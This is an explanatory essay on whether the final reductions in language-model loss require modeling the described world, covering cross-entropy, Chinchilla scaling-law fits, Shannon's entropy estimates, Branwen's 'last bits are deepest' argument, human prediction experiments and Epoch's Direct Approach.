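# Whether the Last Reductions in Language-Model Loss Require Modeling the World

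## What language-model loss measures and how much of it is left

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining lowers a single number called the loss.

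Most of the fall in language-model loss comes from learning spelling, grammar and common word pairings. Some people think a model can achieve the rest by collecting more surface patterns. Others think it must eventually track the situation the text describes, such as who is still in the room or where the pieces stand on a chessboard, and that the last reductions demand the most from the model. Both views are claims about loss, so the first step is to establish what loss measures and how much of it today's models can still remove.

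### Scoring one sentence

The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." can be split into six tokens, counting the full stop as one. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| ferry | 0.002 | 6.21 | 8.97 |
| leaves | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| at | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| noon | 0.08 | 2.53 | 3.64 |
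| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The score of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural and the bit if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token given a probability of 1 scores zero, and a token given a probability of 1 in 500 scores 6.2 nats. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average score per token, which in this example is 15.65 nats divided by six, or 2.61 nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. The perplexity here is 13.6, which means the model did as well on average as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens at each step.

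An average loss can also be split into the contributions of single tokens or classes of tokens, which is called a token-level decomposition. In the example sentence, "ferry" accounts for 40 per cent of the total and "at" for 6 per cent. The decomposition shows where the loss falls but not why. The loss on "ferry" would be 6.2 nats whether nobody could have foreseen the word or an earlier paragraph about a harbour had made it likely.

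### The part no model can remove

Suppose a text gives the result of a fair coin toss. The best possible prediction assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of "heads" and "tails", and its average loss is 0.69 nats. A model that assigns 0.8 to "heads" and 0.2 to "tails" has an average loss of 0.92 nats. The difference of 0.22 nats comes from the model's error, so a better model could remove it, but no model could bring the average loss below 0.69 nats.

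The same split holds for any text. Write p for the true probability of the next token given what precedes it and q for the model's. For each token, −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q). Averaging over the text gives

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of q from p.

The entropy depends only on the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the entropy irreducible loss and the divergence reducible loss. Only the size of the reducible loss, also called the excess loss, matters for what a better model could still learn.

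Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also give a second interpretation of the excess loss, which applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent turn up 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for its other predictions. For such a model, the excess loss equals the information about the next token that is in the preceding text but missing from the model's prediction. A model that always predicted each token at its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but would use none of the information in the context. When they fitted corrections to the predictions of 45 openly released models, the loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. Such corrections can miss some kinds of miscalibration, but the result suggests that the excess in real models is mostly unused information.

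The "irreducible" entropy depends on how much preceding text the model reads, the kind of text, and, when measured per token, how the text is split into tokens. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, conditioning on more text never raises entropy, so the lowest possible loss for a model that reads ten pages back is no higher than for one that reads only a paragraph back.

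### How much is left: the case of Chinchilla

Nobody can look up the true probabilities of natural text, so researchers estimate the floor from the way loss falls as models grow. The fall is regular enough to fit with a formula, a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to a little over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

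L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with loss in nats per token.

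Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the parameter term, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which gives 0.163. The two terms add up to an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token.

That figure is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They traced the original's poor fit to rounding in the printed exponents and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

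| Constants | E | Model-size term | Data term | Excess loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |

(Rounding explains mismatches in the last digit.) The corrected fit puts Chinchilla about 0.16 nats per token above the floor, which is 8 per cent of its loss, so "the last nats" are tenths of a nat. A perfect predictor would give the right token a probability about 17 per cent higher, in the geometric mean, than Chinchilla does. By the same fit, a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is 0.71 nats above the floor. Halving both remaining terms of the fit from their values for Chinchilla takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data,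 or nearly fifty times the computation.

These figures all depend on E, which is an extrapolation, since no training run has come near unlimited size and data. Even Chinchilla's total in the table is a prediction, because Chinchilla lies well outside the range of models used for the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of 0.03, a fifth of the excess loss their fit leaves. The two fits agree fairly well on Chinchilla's loss but much less well on the lowest loss a model could reach. Between the unrounded original and the refit, the predicted total changes by 0.05 nats and E changes by 0.12.

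The floor is hard to pin down for other models too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from the open Pythia family and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. An error in the floor therefore leads to errors in the other constants, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also points out. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a 9.7-billion-parameter model from another open family, Delphi, on web text from August 2026 and got a loss of 0.446 nats per byte. They allowed for floors from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. Depending on the floor, the excess is between 0.55 and 0.92 nats per token, at Delphi's 4.9 bytes per token. This excess can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's because the text and training data differ.

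*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) equates the fitted floor, E, with the entropy of the data only under assumptions about what happens with infinite data and computation. If every model in a fit failed at some class of tokens, and failed about equally at all sizes, the formula would include the resulting loss in E, as though it were randomness. A fitted floor therefore cannot show that these models have nothing deeper left to learn about the world.

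Frontier developers seldom publish their models' loss. Outsiders can measure it only for models whose weights or full probabilities they can access, so the worked example is still a model from 2022.

### Bits per character and Shannon's estimate

Loss in bits per character can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently, but loss per token cannot. Dividing nats per token by 0.693 gives bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character. The ferry sentence has a total loss of 22.6 bits over 25 characters, or 0.90 bits per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of four to five characters per token for four openly available models. If Chinchilla's tokens are of similar length, its loss of 1.97 nats per token is between 0.57 and 0.71 bits per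 character, and its excess of 0.16 nats is about 0.05. The first range is consistent with the 0.667 bits per byte that Hoffmann and colleagues measured directly on general web pages, where a byte is nearly always one character. They measured 0.337 on computer code and 1.111 on a set of mathematics exercises, so a model's loss depends on the mixture of text used to measure it.

People tried to measure the entropy of English long before these models existed. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess a text letter by letter, with spaces counted as a 27th letter, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon used how often the first, second and later guesses were right to derive bounds on the entropy of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and warned of considerable sampling error.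 Later work lowered the upper bound. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite a gambling experiment by Cover and King that gave at most 1.25, and Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, argues for 1.1 or less.

Chinchilla's 0.667 is close to Shannon's lower bound, but that doesn't show that the model is near the lowest possible loss. Shannon's bounds are 0.7 bits per character apart. At four to five characters per token, that is about two nats per token, as much as Chinchilla's entire loss and roughly ten times the excess in dispute. The bounds also apply only to 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that their models' loss fell within the bounds at that length, but on web text it kept falling as context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau. On poetry it did seem to level off.

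### Why a token can be hard

A model can incur loss on a token for different reasons, and only some of them concern the world the text describes. The example sentences here are invented unless a source is named.

A model can predict the token "on" in "the outcome depends on" using only a shortcut, a rule that predicts well from surface patterns without representing what the text is about. The simplest model that works this way is an n-gram model, which predicts each token by counting what followed the previous n−1 tokens in its training text. Shortcuts can also be hard to learn, because many are rare and a model needs enough examples of each one.

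To predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", a model needs to have stored the fact, because it can't be inferred from the rest of the sentence. Names in fiction can instead be predicted from earlier text. If a story introduces an Inspector Halvorsen on its first page, the word "Inspector" on its fifth makes "Halvorsen" likely, and the model needs only to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. This is associative recall, and it works equally well for names that never appeared in training.

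Latent state means facts about the described situation that the text does not repeat but that affect what comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on a sentence in which a librarian helps a child pick out a book because "she" likes to encourage reading. The model then had to name the person "she" refers to, and the correct next token was "librarian". The sentence leaves the reader to infer who likes to encourage reading, which is a fact about the scene. The example also shows that the categories are hard to tell apart from a model's output, because "librarian" and "reading" often occur together and a model relying only on that word pairing would give the same answer.

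A world model is an internal representation of latent state, with rules for updating it, that the predictor uses. One token that tests for a world model is "five" in "She put four coins in the jar, took one out and added two. The jar now holds five." The answer does not appear earlier in the text, and to get it reliably for any numbers and any order of events, a model has to update the count after each change. However, a model might have memorised this particular case.

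Some tokens are random. After "the coin came down", nothing determines whether "heads" or "tails" follows, so the loss on that token is part of the irreducible loss. A model can therefore have a high loss on a passage that it fully understands.

The question, then, is whether there is a level of excess loss above zero on ordinary text that no model can get below using only shortcuts, stored facts and recall. Any further reduction would require a world model. If such a level exists, the next question is whether trained models have reached it.

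## The argument that the last bits are the deepest

The best-known argument that such a level exists dates from the arrival of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) argued that "the last bits are deepest" because a model in training learns the easy regularities of text first, and the remaining loss comes from predictions that require understanding.

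### From letter frequencies to other minds

Branwen describes a model that predicts text one character at a time, so he gives its loss in bits per character. An untrained model treats all 256 possible values of a byte as equally likely, which gives a loss of 8 bits. The later figures are rough illustrations based on his watching small character-level networks train.

| What the model has learned so far | Loss, bits per character |
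|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words turn up near each other | just under 3 |
| Word order and simple syntax | about 2 |
| Pronouns, genre, a few human-sounding sentences in a row | 1 to 2 |
| (A person, for comparison) | 0.7 |

Letter frequencies are simple and every character gives evidence about them, so the model learns them almost at once. Words take longer because each one appears only occasionally. The model then learns which words tend to appear together. After "Jefferson", for example, "Washington" may appear soon, so the model should give "W" some probability, and if "W" comes, it should give "ashington" nearly all of it. Word order begins to matter at around 2 bits, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington". Branwen thinks n-gram models start to fall behind here,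 because they can store longer and longer fragments of text but cannot keep brackets and quotation marks balanced. By his figures, the model has now removed 6 of the 7.3 bits that separate an untrained model from a person.

Branwen next uses pronouns to show how little a real gain in competence changes the average loss. The sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" has 73 characters. A model that has learned nothing about names and gender gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, so its loss on the correct pronoun is one bit. A model that has learned that Janelle is a woman's name has almost no loss there. The difference is one bit in 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character, and the average gain is even smaller across text that includes sentences with no pronoun to resolve. However, the example requires less of a model than Branwen's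 conclusion suggests, because an association between the name and the pronoun is enough, and that is a word pairing like any other. The model would have to follow the scene to resolve the pronoun only if another woman, such as Janelle's sister, were also present.

The errors that remain after this are rarer still. For example, a character who is alive in one sentence is dead ten sentences later, ice cream melts in the freezer, or an essay drifts away from its conclusion. Branwen puts errors of this kind at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He writes that people get close to 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits below the models. He attributes this gap to everything the models still get wrong, including causality, common sense, and the motives of a dozen people scheming at a dinner party.

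Branwen supports the point with an analogy to human behavior. Most of what anyone does consists of actions nearly everyone can perform, such as picking up a mug or walking down a flight of stairs. People differ in their rare decisions, and a single one can put someone in prison. A small average improvement matters a great deal if it comes from making those decisions better. Branwen also reports that the final small reductions in loss seemed to him to make a substantial difference to the text a model writes, but he gives no measurements.

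### Compression as a test of intelligence

The idea is older than GPT-3. A good code spends log2(1/P) bits on a string of probability P, so a better predictor of text is also a better compressor of it. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, used this to connect compression with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the machine knew the probability P(s) of every string s that people might write. Given a question q, it could work out the probability of any answer a as

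P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and choose its answer in those proportions. Its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, and the judge would have nothing to go on.

Mahoney's earlier paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and concludes that optimal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. The machine passes whenever its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the person's do. A judge with a poor idea of how people answer may therefore pick a machine that models people badly as the human.

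This argument shows that a predictor with no excess loss would answer questions as people do, but it implies nothing about a predictor with a tenth of a bit of excess loss. Branwen's claim is about what happens as excess loss approaches zero. Mahoney acknowledged that whether his benchmark would lead to artificial intelligence "is not known."

A related argument starts from a proof by Marcus Hutter, cited by Mahoney, that an ideal agent should assume its environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed. In OpenAI's recorded discussion of how it trained GPT-4.5 (2025), Daniel Selsam, a researcher at the company, drew on the same tradition. He said that pretraining approximates a search for the shortest program that explains what people have written. It remains unclear how good the approximation is, since no computer can carry out Hutter's ideal search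 in general.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more concrete illustration in 2023. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a model has to understand the book to predict that name well. If ten suspects are equally likely, knowing the name saves 3.3 bits, once per novel. A model can also get part of that saving by simpler methods, such as ruling out names that have not appeared, favouring the least suspicious guest, or remembering the ending from a review.

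In the earlier statement that Branwen quotes, from *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert and colleagues (2011) asked whether a program could learn the grammar of English and the nature of the world from a similarly small number, the 0.2 bits per character that separate people from simple n-gram models. The 0.2 is the difference between 1.46 bits for Teahan and Cleary's n-gram model and 1.25 for the people in Cover and King's gambling experiment. Branwen's quotation leaves out the 1.25.

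It also leaves out that Collobert and colleagues went on to reject the loss as a training target. They argued that the most frequent phrases largely determine its value, even though a rare but legal phrase is just as informative about syntax. They also thought that measuring such small differences reliably might take prohibitively large amounts of text. They therefore trained their network to score a real phrase above the same phrase with its middle word replaced. Like Branwen, they thought that knowledge of the world might account for a very small part of the loss, but they took this as a reason to train on something else.

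### Three premises and their critics

Branwen's argument combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Shallow gains run out. At some point in training, more spelling, grammar and word pairings hardly lower the loss, and some excess loss is still left.
- What is left needs reasoning. The model can remove the rest only by working out things about the situation in the text, and more memorised facts would not do instead.
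- Training finds the reasoning. Faced with such predictions, the training procedure produces a model that reasons and not one with a bigger lookup table.

Shallow gains may not run out, because English has a great many shortcuts. Every idiom, product name and legal formula is one, and most are rare. A larger model trained on more text can keep learning them, so shallow gains may continue alongside the deep ones and dominate the average throughout. Scheibner and colleagues found some support for this. Three of their four models had almost the same loss with more than 1,000 characters of context, but their losses differed considerably with fewer than 100. Apparently a model can compress long texts well while still missing some regularities of spelling and grammar. However, in the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, the loss at short range settled quickly and the loss at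 long range improved slowly, which fits the order Branwen describes. The long-range improvement doesn't necessarily show reasoning, since the model may be using distant text only for associative recall.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disputes the claim that reducing the remaining loss requires reasoning. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that most internet text is so poor that developers need very large models to compress it, and that most of this compression is memory work, not cognitive work. This is plausible because a model that learns the birthplace of one more minor footballer lowers its loss on every page that mentions it. The supply of such facts is practically endless, and reasoning cannot replace them. Memorized facts are little help in situations nobody has written about, so some of the remaining loss probably requires reasoning.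 Branwen's argument needs a stronger premise, because if only some of the loss requires reasoning, a model could keep lowering its loss for a very long time by other means.

Branwen argues that training finds the reasoning because reasoning eventually takes less space than memorization. A network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, so early in training a lookup table is more economical. But the training text contains far more sums than that, and a table of them all would be enormous, so after enough examples the simplest model that predicts the sums is one that adds.

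The argument works well for addition, where one short rule covers an unlimited number of cases. It works less well for stories, where a model can use shortcuts. For example, the rule that anyone who speaks is alive is simple and nearly always right, and a model can apply it without tracking who has died. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and two models can reach the same average loss with different mixtures of facts, shortcuts and reasoning, so the loss alone does not determine what a model has learned.

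Mahoney's benchmark asks programs to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia. He kept the file that small partly because, with far more text, a program could judge how likely a sentence is by counting how often it occurs. He also added the size of the decompression program to the score, so that nobody could win by hiding a copy of the text inside it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on roughly 6,000 times as much text, and its loss doesn't count the size of the model. Its training therefore favors learning rules over memorizing text less strongly than Mahoney's contest does, although no model can store everything.

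Late gains can also matter because small improvements in reliability compound over a long answer. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares writing a long answer to making a computer chip in hundreds of steps. If a model gets each token of a 1,000-token answer acceptably right 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole answer comes out right 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, the figure is 90 per cent. A tiny improvement in reliability could thus take a model from failing a test to passing it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the answer, which is often not the case, but it shows that a sudden gain in usefulness does not have to come from a new ability to reason.

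Branwen raised several of these objections himself, under the heading "Reasons for doubt". He called the thesis logically impeccable but said he had never found it convincing. It reminded him of theoretical designs for artificial intelligence that work perfectly on computers larger than the universe. He suggested that the signal from logical reasoning might be so faint that detecting it would take more text than exists. The models might also be far too small, or they might have the wrong architecture and level off at poor performance. Or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning anything higher-level, which is close to Karpathy's complaint.

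GPT-3 changed his mind. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 had largely failed to do, and its loss was still falling along the predicted curve. This is good evidence that new abilities arrive as loss falls, but weaker evidence for the three premises. GPT-3 also knew many more facts than GPT-2, and the total loss does not show how much of the improvement came from those facts and how much from the new abilities.

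### The human benchmark

The essay relies heavily on its comparison with people, because if a person reaches 0.7 bits per character and a model does not, the difference seems to measure the understanding that the model lacks. No experiment that Branwen cites measured a person predicting that well. The figure is close to Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of the text, which is not a score that his subjects achieved. Cover and King's figure of 1.25 does come from people's bets. Mahoney considers it too high as an estimate of the entropy because people overrate unlikely events, but an estimate of how well people predict should include their mistakes. Shannon's text also had no capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimates add about 0.25 bits per character for good compression programs.

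The models' losses in the essay are in different units from the human figure and from one another. Branwen uses OpenAI's scaling formula to calculate a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, apparently in nats per token. For GPT-2, he takes the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which gives 3.3 bits per token. The table converts each figure to bits per character, assuming four to five characters per token.

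| Predictor | Figure in the essay | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 bits per token | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73, apparently nats per token | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| A person, main text | 0.7 bits per character | 0.7 |
| A person, footnote | 0.86, in the same unit as GPT-3 | 0.25 to 0.31 |

Branwen concluded that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats. More importantly, GPT-3 was already below 0.7 bits per character. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the gap said to contain "everything" the model misses had closed by the time Branwen described it.

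In the footnote Branwen is much more cautious. He writes that it is "hard to say" how the models compare with people, and his best guess is that GPT-3 makes about twice a person's error. That gives the human loss of 0.86 in the table, which he estimates a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation to match. The two human figures in the essay therefore differ by more than a factor of two. The lower one is about half the irreducible loss of 1.7 to 1.8 nats per token in the fits to Chinchilla's family of models. Branwen could extrapolate to a loss that low only because his formula has no term for irreducible loss, so the loss it predicts keeps falling toward zero as computation increases.

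One source for his guess was a human perplexity of 12 on a collection of news sentences. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced that figure to a study in which people rated sentences for how human they sounded. The study fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of much weaker models and extended it far beyond the data. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the result and ran a direct comparison at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

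### People and models at the same game

In the first of two games, 60 people worked through passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each position the player guessed the single most likely next token, then saw the right answer. Shlegeris and colleagues left out tokens that players could not enter on the website, such as line breaks. Over 18,530 guesses the players were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and their scores stayed between 26 and 32 per cent.

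Naming the likeliest token is not quite what models train for, since the loss depends on the whole distribution. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game approached them indirectly. Each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens. One was the true continuation and the other came from the small version of GPT-2. The player chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, that a given candidate was the true one. Such an answer gives the ratio r(x, y) between the player's probabilities for a candidate x and the true token y. The probability of the true token then follows from

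h(y) = 1 / (sum of r(x, y) over all tokens x).

Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of tokens that GPT-2 considered likely, with weights to correct for the sampling. They adjusted the scoring so that players could not gain by guessing which token a machine had written. From 1,640 comparisons they concluded that people had a higher perplexity than even small models.

The second result is less reliable than the first. It covers only 120 positions, it assumes that all players share one set of probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage will look bad at predicting language. Unfamiliar tokens lowered players' scores in both games. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words in the first game, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, although the filter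 may also have removed rare names that models know and people don't. Five hours of practice is also very little compared with a model's training. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat the small version of GPT-2 with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

Other work also suggests that language models predict text better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an experiment with a podcast transcript in which 50 people together got 28 per cent of words right and GPT-2 got 36. Researchers who study reading had used language models to explain reading behaviour, on the theory that readers also predict upcoming words. In the last few years the models have become better at prediction and worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than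 readers can.

These results show that human-level loss doesn't imply human-level understanding. GPT-2 matched or beat people at predicting web text, yet people still wrote far more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, down to how often a spelling or a surname occurs. A model that beats a person by half a bit on each of 99 tokens and does ten bits worse on the hundredth is still well ahead on average, even if only the hundredth required thought.

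Branwen's conclusion still holds under a stricter condition. At one point he imagines a model that predicts the next character as well as a person does for every string, and asks how anyone could deny that it understands. GPT-2 never met that condition, because matching people on average is much easier than matching them on every string. He has since accepted that his original account is incomplete. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he says it is an unsolved puzzle in the field that even GPT-2 appears superhuman at next-token prediction yet falls far short of people on practical tasks. He suggests that people seem to predict the more important tokens better, but he does not know how.

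## What a small average loss can and cannot hide

Suppose predicting one token in 1,000 requires reasoning about the situation the text describes, and the ability to do so lowers the loss on each such token by 2 nats, for example by raising the probability of the right answer from 14 per cent to nearly 100. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.002 nats. Chinchilla's estimated excess loss is nearly eighty times as large, and the standard error of the estimated irreducible loss is fifteen times as large. These numbers for the reasoning tokens are invented, but if they are roughly right, nobody could tell from Chinchilla's loss whether it could reason in this way.

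The reduction in loss adds up over a long text. A text of 10,000 tokens contains ten that require reasoning, and reasoning lowers the total loss on those ten by 20 nats. The model that reasons therefore gives the whole text a probability about 485 million times higher, which is more than enough to tell the two models apart.

Image classifiers show a related effect. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses synthetic images for which the true probability of each label is known exactly, so the removable error can be measured separately. That error kept shrinking long after the total loss looked flat.

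### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned this accumulation into a method for forecasting AI, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and wants to know whether it came from a person or a model. An ideal judge knows the true probability p of each token and the model's probability q. After each token, the judge adds log(p/q) to a running total and stops once the total is large enough to decide. Starting from even odds, 99 per cent confidence takes log 99, or 4.6 nats. On text that people wrote, log(p/q) averages out to the model's excess loss, so

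tokens needed ≈ 4.6 / excess loss per token.

An ideal judge would need about 2,300 tokens to detect the missing reasoning in the example above, but only 29 to detect Chinchilla, because all of Chinchilla's other errors count too.

Human judges need many more tokens than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need a constant multiple of the ideal number, and call this multiple the slowdown. With a slowdown of 50, Chinchilla could pass for human for about 1,500 tokens. They then consider how long a model must pass for human before it can do a given job. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level, since very few games last that long.

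To estimate what transformative AI would require, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch staff. The central ranges were 10 to 289 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text. Using the middle of both ranges and 90 per cent confidence gives an excess loss of about 0.005 nats per token, a thirtieth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss with 2022 training methods would take hundreds of millions of times as much computation as Chinchilla used, according to the corrected Chinchilla fit. Barnett and Besiroglu treat their result as a soft upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person, as a Go program can. Epoch AI warns that the forecasts from its interactive version are not its authors' all-things-considered views.

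The method assumes that a model is as competent as an expert if nobody can tell their outputs apart. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a code repository that could equally well have come from an expert programmer or an AI. This assumption is reasonable for long outputs. The constant slowdown is harder to defend, because it implies that a reader extracts the same fraction of the available evidence from every kind of error. Readers learn almost nothing from a surname that appears slightly too often, but they notice immediately when a dead character speaks. A reader could therefore take much longer to detect one model than another with the same excess loss. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown and check whether it is constant, but they had not run it.

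A model can also predict human text well and still make detectable mistakes when it writes. The excess loss measures how fast human text provides evidence that it didn't come from the model. On the model's own text, the corresponding rate is the divergence in the opposite direction, of p from q, which a loss measurement doesn't provide. Suppose that at one token in 1,000 a model gives a probability of 5 per cent to something no writer would say. On human text this adds 0.05 nats to the loss at each such token, or 0.00005 nats per token overall. When the model writes, it makes such a mistake about once in 20,000 tokens, or about five times in a novel of 100,000 tokens, and a single one is enough to show that a human didn't write the text.

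### Prediction with a short memory

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that a predictor can ignore much of the past and still have a small average excess loss. Their theorem uses mutual information, the number of nats by which knowing one stretch of text reduces the entropy of another. If the past and future of a text share at most I nats of mutual information, the best predictor that sees only the last I/ε tokens has an average excess loss of at most ε over the best predictor that sees the entire past.

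The proof is short. Let A be everything before some point in the text, and let x1 to xℓ be the next ℓ tokens. The chain rule for mutual information splits what A shares with this block into one term per token:

I(A; x1…xℓ) = I(A; x1) + I(A; x2 | x1) + … + I(A; xℓ | x1…xℓ−1).

The left side is at most I. Each term on the right is the average excess loss, at that token, of a predictor that uses the block so far but not A. A predictor that always uses the last ℓ tokens does at least as well, because those tokens include the block so far and the end of A. Its ℓ excess losses therefore add up to at most I, and their average is at most I/ℓ. Setting ℓ to I/ε gives the theorem.

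Intuitively, a predictor with a short memory can't keep predicting badly because of the same missing fact. If a token is hard to predict only because the predictor no longer has some earlier information, the token reveals part of that information, which helps predict the tokens that follow.

A hidden Markov model is a simple example of a source with latent state. It moves at random among n hidden states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. The past helps predict the future only by indicating which state the source is in, so I is at most log n. With 2^20 states, about a million, I is at most 13.9 nats, enough for twenty yes-or-no facts, such as which of twenty characters are still alive. For ε = 0.01, the predictor needs to see about 1,390 tokens, even if some of the facts were settled a million tokens ago.

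However, failing at every reasoning token in the earlier example would add 0.002 nats to a model's average loss, which is one fifth of an average error of 0.01 nats. To guarantee an error below 0.002 nats, the window would have to be about 6,900 tokens long.

Sharan and colleagues also showed that the window can't be much shorter in general. For any ε below a quarter and any large enough n, there is an n-state hidden Markov model for which no predictor, even with unlimited computation, can get its average error below ε from only the last c·log n/ε tokens, where c is a constant below 1. Some sources therefore require a window about as long as the theorem allows, though others need a much shorter one. For example, if a source repeats the same random string of a million binary digits forever, a predictor needs only a few dozen digits to find its place in the string.

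### Tables, long texts and rare failures

The theorem limits how much memory a predictor needs, but it doesn't cover how the predictor turns the window into a prediction. In the earlier example of the coins in the jar, a predictor that doesn't count needs a table with an entry for every possible window.

Such a table is far too large to learn. With d possible tokens and a window of ℓ tokens, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d^(ℓ+1). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,390, this is more than 10^6,500, whereas Chinchilla trained on about 10^12 tokens. Real text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, but even a table of three-token windows has 125 trillion possible entries, ninety times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. A hidden Markov model with 2^20 states and the same vocabulary has about 1.15 trillion parameters, and a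 model that tracks twenty facts separately could have far fewer. A predictor that represents the latent state can therefore be much smaller than a table, so Branwen's point about addition also applies to world models.

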